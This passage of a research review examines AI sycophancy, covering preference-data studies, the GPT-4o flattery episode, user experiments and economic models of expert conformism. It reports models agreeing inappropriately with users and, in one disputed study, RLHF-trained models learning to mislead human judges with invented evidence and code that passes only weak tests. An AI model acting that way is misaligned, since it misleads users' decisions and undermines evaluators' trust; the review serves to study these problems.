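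The episode fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that a system becomes more sycophantic when the people who write the questions also rate the answers. It is also the best-documented case in a product that millions of people used. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report an experiment that removed only the users' ratings. Its account also suggests that reward signals need not favour agreement, since the main signal had been limiting it.

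### Agreement with people who are right

A rater who prefers an agreeable answer may prefer it because it is correct. To separate agreeableness from correctness, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measures inappropriate agreement, defined as endorsing a claim that the model should have corrected, qualified or resisted. An AI grader first judged whether the user's claim was valid, then placed the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of human judges on about 92 per cent of 299 examples.

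The researchers applied this grader to three preference datasets. HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used, records the choices of paid workers who imagined they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena records the votes of people who put their own questions to two models and compared the answers. Community Alignment records the choices that people in five countries made among four responses.

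| Dataset | Preferred response was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points | Gap in points, inappropriate agreement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

People leaned towards the more agreeable response, but often when agreeing with the user was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The gap nearly disappears in the last column, which counts only comparisons in which one response agreed inappropriately and the other did not.

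People also disliked responses that wrongly challenged a valid claim. Only the rejected response did this in 6.3 per cent of Chatbot Arena comparisons, while only the preferred response did in 2.2 per cent. That gap of about 4 percentage points is twice the gap for inappropriate agreement. Training on these votes could reasonably lead a model to contradict people less, because much of the contradiction was unwarranted.

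The averages hide large differences between kinds of claim. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, such as a one-sided account of a quarrel, people preferred the more agreeable response by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena users also preferred the less agreeable response, by 3.5 points, when they made an invalid claim but showed that they were open to criticism.

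Chatbot Arena, the dataset in which people most clearly rated answers to their own questions, has the largest gap for invalid moral claims. This again fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, though the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and participants.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. They disagree with Sharma and colleagues more about the importance of this preference than about its size. In HH-RLHF, when one response was more agreeable than the other, people chose it about 59 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues' limit of 6 points for any one feature implies at most about 56 per cent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found small differences in four datasets when they measured excessive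 validation of the way users like to see themselves.

A small preference for agreement can still have a large effect if training is strong enough. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of two responses agreed inappropriately, people chose it about 55 per cent of the time. In the idealised version of RLHF in the previous section, if this preference were the only difference between agreeing and correcting answers, a model that agreed with a false belief 30 per cent of the time before training would agree 35 per cent of the time afterwards at *β* = 1 and 56 per cent at *β* = 5. Real reward models respond to many other features of an answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not train any models on the three datasets, so their results do not show how much sycophancy the data would produce.

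The researchers also repeated the grading with two other AI models. With all three graders, people leaned towards the more agreeable response in every dataset, but the graders often disagreed about individual responses. The main grader flagged 42 per cent of responses as inappropriate agreement, and another flagged 31 per cent. If some of these disagreements are random mistakes, the real gaps would be larger than the measured ones.

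The study comes from Meta, which trains and sells AI systems, so the company has an interest in the finding that human feedback is not mainly to blame. Three of the researchers also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that shows the least bias, and the team recommends collecting data from more diverse people, as that dataset does. The researchers have published their code, so others can check the result.

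### Learning to look right

A model can win a rater's approval by agreeing with them, but a rater who can't check an answer may also choose the one that is argued better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training teaches models to exploit this. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. They trained small models with RLHF, then asked 45 people to judge answers from before and after the training, allowing three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

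After the training, the judges' approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14 on the programs, but accuracy barely improved. With one reward model, the share of wrong answers to the reading questions that judges approved rose from 41 to 65 per cent. The trained model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. It also produced programs that passed the simple tests people usually wrote but failed harder ones.

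This is closer to the economists' concern with seeming competent than most work on sycophancy, because the judges had expressed no opinion for the model to agree with. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. The experiment still clearly illustrates how a model could do so, but its figures are no longer a reliable guide to how much ordinary training causes this.

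### Agreement without ratings

Some developers now replace many of their human raters with an AI judge that scores responses against written criteria. These criteria can favour agreement even if no person ever chose an agreeable answer. In their second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write criteria for judging responses by values such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions did not mention sycophancy. For "social harmony", the model's criteria rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

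The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect. For each one, they trained a copy of a small Llama model with a judge that emphasised the value, and another copy with a judge that emphasised its opposite. The first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of tests and the second in 36.9 per cent, a difference of 2.95 points. For all 20 values, the copy trained to emphasise the value was more agreeable than the copy trained to emphasise its opposite. Models trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.9 per cent of tests, so emphasising the values added only about 2 points.

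The gap was about 1 point after a quarter of the training and was still growing when training stopped. But the researchers had chosen the values to produce an effect. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows how a well-meant instruction can go wrong, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

A friendly style can have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 3,667 exchanges from real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models to imitate the warm replies, without using raters or a reward model, and tested the models on medical questions, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

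On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. When the user also stated a false belief, the difference was 11 points. When the user said he was sad, it was about 12 points, compared with about 7 when the same questions included nothing personal. The researchers also trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the warm style, rather than the extra training, seems to have caused the mistakes. The warm models mostly did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests might not notice the problem.

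One explanation is that people who want to be kind often soften the truth, and a model trained on their writing may have learned to associate kindness with doing so. But the researchers started from models that developers had already trained as assistants, often with human feedback, and that earlier training may have taught the models to associate a warm tone with agreement. User approval could also contribute less directly, since companies presumably make chatbots warm because they expect users to like it. The version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026 has a more cautious title, in which training models to be warm "can" reduce accuracy.

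### What the model knows about the user

The largest effect in the Meta study required no training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues created 3,298 messages from fictional people, each designed to tempt a model into endorsing a doubtful claim. In one, a student with three days to submit a college application asks for approval of an essay that relies on an unsupported statistic. The researchers sent the messages to 14 models from five developers, then sent them again with a one-paragraph description of the person directly before each message, much as a chatbot with a memory might receive it.

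The description raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. A long conversation about science and mathematics, with no description, slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so the extra text did not cause the increase. When that conversation came between the description and the message, the increase fell to 2.4 points.

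Prendergast's worker shifts his report towards a hint of what the manager thinks, and a description of the user could give an AI model a similar hint. The description gives the model information about the user without changing the rewards that shaped it. The model may have learned to use such hints from rewards for pleasing people, but it may also have learned this from ordinary writing, in which people adapt what they say to their audience.

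Bhattacharjee and colleagues think their figures probably overstate the effect in practice, because the invented people have sharper opinions than most real users. But Jain and colleagues (2026) used real users' conversations and also found that models often agreed more when they had a profile of the user. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Kelley and Riedl found that models given a description of the user challenged assumptions more when giving personal advice. This may not conflict with the other findings, because a model could challenge more assumptions and still endorse more of the user's doubtful claims.

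### Are newer models better?

Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, which gave some reason to expect that sycophancy would get worse. The Meta study's results are more encouraging. The table compares how often older and newer models from four developers agreed inappropriately, averaged over the study's messages.

| Model | Message alone | With a description of the user | After a long conversation with the same person |
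|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 50% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 34% | 23% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Under 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 43% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 25% | 29% |

In every pair, the newer model did better both when it saw only the message and when it also had a description of the user. After a long conversation, however, Claude 4.6 Sonnet did slightly worse than its predecessor. Its rate rose most when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, from 0.2 to 5.7 per cent. A model that resists a single misleading message can thus become more agreeable as a conversation goes on, which single-message tests would miss.

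The differences between developers are less reliable than those between two models from the same developer. A Claude model wrote the test messages, so other Claude models may have easily recognised the claims as doubtful. A Gemini model graded the answers, including its own. Each model also gave only one reply, so the test does not show whether it would hold its position if the user kept arguing. The study does not cover models released since.

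### How much does approval explain?

When the 14 models were given no description of the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 per cent to 48 per cent. Developers commonly use human feedback in training, and if it led unavoidably to sycophancy, we would expect the rates to be more alike. The developers of the models with low rates may have used different data, added other reward signals or trained specifically against the behaviour. Whatever they did, developers seem able to largely offset the incentive to win approval.

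Differences in how models respond to different users suggest that approval plays a role. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages whose writers seemed unwilling to be contradicted, and with 14 per cent of those whose writers invited criticism. In the preference data, people who seemed unwilling to be contradicted also had a stronger preference for the more agreeable response. Training on their choices would produce this pattern. But a model could also learn it from ordinary writing, because people often placate someone who sounds defensive.

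The public datasets may also be a poor guide to commercial training. Most of their contributors were taking part in research or comparing models out of interest, whereas ChatGPT's users were rating answers to questions about their own lives. OpenAI's account suggests that such users' ratings can favour agreement more strongly, but the company has not published the ratings. The gap in products that learn from their users could therefore be larger than the 2 points found in the public data.

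Human approval probably contributes to sycophancy, and more so where users rate their own conversations, but these studies do not show that it is the only cause or even the main one. To measure how much it contributes, researchers could train two copies of a model on preference data that differed only in how often people had rewarded unwarranted agreement. They would also need a third copy with no preference training as a baseline, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began.

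## Do users reward agreeable AI advice, and does it change what they decide?

Young fund managers conform partly because employers dismiss those whose unconventional investments fail. AI developers depend on users, who can switch to a rival. If people prefer a system that agrees with them, a developer whose system corrects them will lose customers, and competition will reward conformity much as a labour market can among human experts. This pressure would remain even if developers stopped training on human approval, because they would still have a reason to release whichever version brought more people back. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update partly because users in a trial reacted well to it.

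Agreeable AI advice would do the most harm if it led people to make worse decisions. Two large studies from 2026 have conflicting results on whether it does and whether people want more of it.

### Advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 AI models approved of things that users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice that human advisers had also answered, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts in which the community had blamed the author, and the models sided with the author in 51 per cent of them. The models approved of 47 per cent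 of the potentially harmful actions.

The paper's best-known figure, that AI models approved of users' actions "49% more often than humans", is easy to misread because it appears to be a difference in percentage points. On the requests for advice, human replies approved 39 per cent of the time and the models about 87 per cent. The paper reports this 48-point gap as 48 per cent, although the models approved more than twice as often. The overall figure matches the average of the gaps for the requests for advice (48), the forum posts (51) and the harmful actions (47). The paper does not explain the calculation, but a relative figure for the forum posts would be impossible, because those posts were selected so that the human approval rate was zero.

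These rates also leave out replies that took no clear position, which were most of the replies from both humans and models. With those included, the counts in the paper's preprint imply that humans openly approved in about 12 per cent of their replies to requests for advice, and the models in about 25 per cent. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In one dispute, a man announced his wife's pregnancy to relatives at Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage, and the sister-in-law spent the rest of the day in tears. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system for eight rounds. The table shows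 the difference in ratings, on a seven-point scale, between participants who got approval and those who got disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying how friendly the reply sounded | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply claimed to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
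| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read approving ones. Participants also rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, they trusted the approving AI 6 to 9 per cent more and rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again. Nobody checked whether they did.

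The results of the live experiment are harder to interpret because it compared two opposite versions of the AI. Cheng and colleagues instructed one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Suppose a participant would have rated herself 5 out of 7 for being in the right before the conversation. If the approving AI left her at 5 and the disapproving one lowered her to 4, the measured effect of sycophancy would be one point, although the sycophantic AI had not changed her mind. The preference for the approving AI is ambiguous in the same way, since people may dislike being condemned without wanting flattery.

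Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. When they checked how GPT-4o and GPT-5 would have continued the live conversations, both models approved about as often as the sycophantic version. That version was therefore realistic, but few people would encounter the disapproving version unless they asked for it.

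### Advice on thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group that got no advice. They recruited about 1,500 Americans and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists and psychologists commonly study. The decisions included dividing savings between a safe account and a share fund, forecasting a company's earnings, working out a tax bill, and choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most of the decisions affected what participants earned.

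Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or first talked for up to four minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbot was either an ordinary version or one instructed to make participants feel confident about their leaning and their reasons for it.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 per cent for the more sycophantic version. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported that leaning, and it agreed more than it disagreed in all 30 tasks.

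Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarisation as the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without advice, the gap was about 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's choices vary). Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it by only 0.03, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. The ordinary chatbot therefore moved people away from their initial leanings even though it took their side.

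Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the result. About 85 per cent correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82 per cent expected it to push people further apart. Only six predicted the actual pattern, in which advice brings people closer together but sycophancy reduces this effect.

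One-sided advice can still weaken people's initial leaning if it contains counterarguments they hadn't considered. Suppose a man leaning towards buying shares already has three good reasons to do so. A chatbot gives him five arguments for buying them, including his own three, and three arguments against. Only two of the arguments for buying are new to him, but all three arguments against are new.

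The results fit this explanation. On questions with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, so the conversations did more than add random noise to their choices. Extra thinking time doesn't explain the result either, because the effect was no larger in tasks where people deliberated longer. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors less than the ordinary one, though not always by a clear margin, and made people more confident in their answers.

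### Why the studies disagree

The studies agree on the direction of sycophancy's effect. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one did. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only the two chatbots, they would have concluded, like Cheng and colleagues, that sycophancy hardens people's views. The studies disagree about whether sycophantic advice is worse than no advice, which Cheng and colleagues did not test.

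Some of the findings on personal conflicts also look weaker when sycophantic AI is compared with neutral AI. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with one that gave several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed conflict scenarios with one or the other. After a single conversation, those who used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less than those who used the neutral one. The team overlaps with Cheng's, so a different approach to research is unlikely to explain the contrast. But blaming someone else differs slightly from feeling in the right, and a person can do one without the other.

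Whether a question is personal probably matters too, though the evidence is thinner. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but their moral tasks were decisions such as how much to give a stranger, and no participant had to defend how they had treated a relative. They acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects where a person's identity or self-image is at stake.

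A chatbot can explain how tax bands work, but it also has less to offer in a quarrel, because it has only the user's account of the dispute. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic AI asked users to consider the other person's perspective in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies, whereas 38 per cent of the arguments from Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot went against the participant's leaning. If new counterarguments are what moderate people's views, an AI that takes the user's side without offering any should do more harm.

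Another possible explanation is that people's attitudes are easier to shift than their choices. Cheng and colleagues mostly measured how people felt and what they intended, while Conlon and Schwardmann mostly measured decisions that affected people's pay. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Advice seemed to push people apart in only one of the 30 decisions, which was about the price they would pay for coffee. That decision was hypothetical, as were some of the others, but one such result in 30 could easily be chance. Apologising in a letter is also closer to a choice than to an attitude, even when the dispute is imaginary.

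AI's effect on political attitudes also seems to depend on how sycophantic the AI is. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, however, that study found that standard models had no effect on political attitudes, while versions explicitly instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did.

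### Three weeks of advice

In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either go without AI or discuss personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI in 12 conversations over three weeks. This let them study the effects of regular AI advice, which a single conversation can't show. The researchers chose topics where approval could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

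People who used the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it than people who used the neutral one, and the difference grew over the three weeks, although the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. They also became more willing to take their problems to it. On a seven-point scale, the gap between their willingness to ask close friends and family and their willingness to ask the AI was 0.37 points smaller than it was for users of the neutral AI.

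They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people compare their friends with an AI that makes them feel understood without effort. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem.

These effects are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. People did not spend less time with others, and the sycophantic AI did not make them significantly more certain of their views, less humble about what they knew, or more inclined to think themselves better than average. Three weeks of using it therefore changed whom people wanted to ask for advice more clearly than it changed their judgment. That could still affect their later decisions if they stop asking friends who are willing to disagree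 with them, but the experiment was too short to show whether this happens.

### Do users notice and discount flattery?

Clients who know that an analyst always agrees with them learn to ignore her, and users might do the same with an AI. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes how people try to detect such agreement, drawing on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Some users noticed that every answer began with stock praise, and some noticed that the answer changed when they reworded the question. Others tested ChatGPT by proposing business ideas they knew were bad, pretending to be somebody else, or putting the same question to a rival system.

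By a rough keyword count, about 9 per cent of the discussion contained serious concerns about sycophancy. That figure is a poor guide to users in general, because people who have noticed flattery are more likely to write about it. Some people who noticed it wanted it, particularly those who were isolated or dealing with trauma.

Experiments suggest that noticing AI flattery is not enough to prevent its influence. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants what they disliked about AI, and those who mentioned sycophancy or flattery responded to the advice no differently from the rest. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Participants in the live experiment seemed to see the sycophantic and disapproving AIs as about equally impartial, with about 7 per cent spontaneously describing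 the first as objective or fair and about 8 per cent the second.

Users who watch for flattery may also miss the kind of sycophancy that affects their decisions most. Conlon and Schwardmann compared different signs of sycophancy and found that the share of supporting arguments best predicted how far advice moved people's decisions, while flattering language predicted it least. A missing counterargument is harder to spot than praise, unless the user already knows it. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, a 2026 study by Sun and Wang found that agreement without flattery increased trust. Users who punish obvious praise could therefore push developers towards a plainer style without making the advice any less one-sided.

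### What competition rewards

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that what people say they want from an AI can differ from what they prefer when they use one. Participants in research by Ibrahim and colleagues said emotional support mattered much less to them from an AI than from someone close. But when 500 other people talked briefly with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, without knowing which was which, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and were no more likely than people who chose another AI to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

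In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. Their choice had a small chance of determining which chatbot they got later. The differences are tiny, but they go against the idea that users always want more agreement.

Both results make sense if people like agreement, but only up to a point. Ibrahim and colleagues offered people agreement or none, while Conlon and Schwardmann offered them the usual amount or more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that developers may already supply about as much agreement as users want. If so, competition would keep AI systems sycophantic without making them steadily more so.

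Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models on sale from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as their more sycophantic chatbot. They found no significant increase in one-sidedness since 2024, though the test covered only the first reply to an impersonal question and could miss a trend in personal advice.

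Users' tastes also vary, which limits how far competition can push all developers in the same direction. If three developers served people with the preferences that Ibrahim and colleagues found, and all three sold a sycophantic system, each would get a third of the users. One that switched to balanced advice could attract up to 45 per cent, because that many people preferred the neutral or the challenging AI. Users would then divide by how much agreement they like, much as newspaper readers can divide by opinion. Balanced advice would remain available, but people who chose a sycophantic system would not hear it.

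Cheng and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it attracts users, and that market forces alone are unlikely to prevent the harm. Their case is strongest for personal advice, where the evidence of both harm and demand is clearest. When Conlon and Schwardmann let participants choose which decisions to discuss with a chatbot, people asked for help more often with complex questions and those with a correct answer, and less often with moral ones. But they were choosing among tasks set by economists, and a survey cited by Cheng and colleagues found that nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked an AI for relationship advice.

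## Which arrangements get more honest advice from experts and AI systems?

Competition alone will not make AI systems' advice honest if many users prefer a system that agrees with them. Someone has to change how people ask for advice, how they judge it or what they reward. Economists have worked out several such changes for human experts, and AI developers and users can copy most of them.

### Waiting for the result

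Salvatore Nunnari, one of the economists who ran the crystal-ball experiment, advises evaluators to wait and judge experts by how accurate their statements turn out to be (quoted in Todesco, *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*). The models support this advice as long as the audience is no surer of its opinion than the expert is of her evidence.

When the audience is surer than that, judging experts by accuracy makes their advice less honest. The retail analyst who finds late payments still puts the chance of a good year at 57 per cent, so "a good year" is the forecast most likely to be right. A client who rewards accurate forecasts therefore gives her a reason to keep quiet about the payments. Marco Ottaviani, who also worked on the experiment, concludes that firms should trust experts more when the outcome is uncertain. A firm that already has good information gets advice that is less valuable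 and less trustworthy.

The client can avoid this problem by asking for a probability. Suppose he counts a good year as 1 and a bad year as 0, and deducts from her fee the square of the gap between her forecast and the result. If she says 80 per cent, the average deduction is 0.30. If she says 57 per cent, which is what she believes, it is 0.24, and no other forecast gives a lower average. She now has a reason to report her belief, however sure her clients are. The difference is small compared with the effect of luck, so it shows only over many forecasts. The client also controls only his own fee. Other employers will still judge her ability from the same forecasts, and if she cares more about their opinion than about the fee, she will still distort her forecasts.

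An AI developer could ask people to rate an answer after they have acted on it and seen the result. If, on 40 per cent of questions, the rater who is 75 per cent sure of her opinions learned the truth before choosing, she would choose the wrong answer 15 times in 100 instead of 25.

But the advice may determine whether there is a result to rate. If a system talks a user out of opening a café, nobody will find out whether the café would have succeeded. Ratings based on results would penalise encouragement that ended badly but not mistaken discouragement, so they could train a system to be too cautious. A developer who releases a new model every few months also can't wait years to learn how people's careers turned out.

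### Hiding what others think

Prendergast's manager does better if she hides her own estimate until the worker has finished his research. Committee members may also copy their seniors, so some committees ask the least expert member to speak first. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, study committee members who speak in turn and want to appear well informed. They find that choosing the order well can draw out more of what the members know, but not all of it, and that starting with the least expert is not always best.

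For example, suppose a committee thinks a chain has a 75 per cent chance of a good year. A senior analyst is right 80 per cent of the time and a junior 60 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. If the junior speaks first, her evidence is too weak to outweigh the committee's confidence, so she predicts a good year whatever she has found. The senior then reports honestly, and the committee learns only what he knows.

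If the senior speaks first and reports bad signs, the committee's estimate of a good year falls to 43 per cent, which is close enough to 50 for the junior to be honest. Her report then moves the estimate to either 53 or 33 per cent, which could change the decision. If the committee had no view at the start, the usual custom of having the junior speak first would work better. Both could then be honest, whereas a junior who spoke after the senior would copy him.

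*Information aggregation and the order of speech*, a thesis on two experts of unequal ability, concludes that letting the senior expert speak first generally brings out more information, and that letting the experts choose when to speak works even better. According to *Information aggregation in debate*, members of a more able committee may copy each other more and reach a worse decision, presumably because an able early speaker sways the audience more, leaving later speakers less room to disagree.

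A chair could also collect written opinions before anyone speaks. This stops members from copying each other, but they still know what the committee believed beforehand, so the junior who faces a 75 per cent prior would write "good year" anyway.

Users of AI systems can hide their opinions more easily than managers can, because they choose every word the system sees. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested how much hiding an opinion matters at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements, some plain and some beginning "I believe" or "I am convinced". They sent all 440 messages to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two AI graders scored the replies for signs of sycophancy such as flattery and excessive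 agreement.

Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher in replies to statements, and it rose with the user's certainty. Part of this gap may come from how sycophancy was measured, since a grader is unlikely to find excessive agreement with a user who hasn't expressed a view.

Dubois and colleagues then tried three remedies on the statements. They told the model not to be sycophantic, told it to restate the user's message as a question before answering, or had a second model restate it and pass on only the question. On the scale of their statistical model, the plain instruction lowered sycophancy by 0.62, restating by 0.97, and restating by a second model by 1.68. We would expect this ordering from Prendergast's theory, because only the third remedy keeps the user's opinion from the model that answers.

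The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary for the public, advises developers to add the restating instruction to their systems, and users to ask whether something is true instead of stating that it is. Dubois and colleagues used invented messages with no right answer and looked only at the model's first reply, so they don't know whether the method keeps factual answers accurate or works in long conversations. Rewriting a message could also change what the user meant, which matters most when the subject is his health.

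The form of a question also matters. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 everyday choices, such as a user choosing a name for a cat, and allowed them to answer only yes or no. Parikh asked about both options in each choice so that a model's preference for one option would not affect the averages.

| What the user says about the name | Average share of "yes" answers |
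|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |
| "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" | about 72% |

Many newer models agree less often when the user adds "right?" to a plain question. For Claude Fable 5, the drop was 32 points. But it agreed 14 points more often when he added "maybe?", and 105 of the 106 models agreed more when he said that he had already decided. That last message was also a question, so asking a question prevents this extra agreement only if the user leaves out what he thinks.

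A question can invite agreement even when it states no opinion. When the user asked "Should I go with Luna?", the models said yes 71 per cent of the time, averaged over the two names, so they must often have approved both. When the user listed both names and asked whether Luna was the better one, they said yes 31 per cent of the time. Parikh could not tell a "no" from a refusal to choose. His items also have no right answers, so his results measure agreement, not error. Still, a user who wants a comparison should name the alternatives.

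### Seeing the result but not the decision

A principal who sees more of what an expert does won't always get better advice. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that the effect depends on whether she sees the decision itself or its consequences, and that seeing the decision can hurt her.

Suppose a fund manager must buy or avoid shares in a chain that investors think has a 60 per cent chance of a good year. Half of all managers always read the accounts correctly and the rest guess, and none of them knows which kind he is. This manager finds bad signs, which lower his estimate to 33 per cent, so he should avoid the shares. If investors see only whether his decision turned out well, he will, because that gives him the best chance of being right.

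If investors see only what a manager bought, he will buy shares that he expects to do badly, because an able manager would probably have bought them. In this example, able managers buy 60 per cent of the time and guessers 50 per cent, so buying raises investors' estimate of the chance that he is able from 50 to 55 per cent, and not buying lowers it to 44. *The wrong kind of transparency* points out that this conformism harms the principal in two ways. The decision is less likely to be right, and she finds it harder to tell able experts from others because they all do the same thing.

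In a working paper of the same title, Prat (2002) finds that seeing decisions and seeing consequences complement each other. In the example, investors who see what the manager bought can still expect honesty from him if the result becomes known at least 31 per cent of the time. Below that, they would do better not to look at his purchases until they know the result.

Committees can hide individual opinions and publish only the decision. The theory in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* predicts that members who deliberate in private will pool their evidence and vote for whatever the combined evidence supports. If the principal can watch both the discussion and the vote, each member will vote for their own first opinion, and less able members will do so even when they have come to think it wrong. Switching after the discussion would show the principal that a member's evidence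 was weak.

Committees that meet in private may be less well prepared, though. After the Federal Reserve began publishing its transcripts, newer members came to meetings better prepared, even as they took less part in the debate over interest rates. Privacy also doesn't help a client who consults a single adviser, because the client must hear the advice to act on it.

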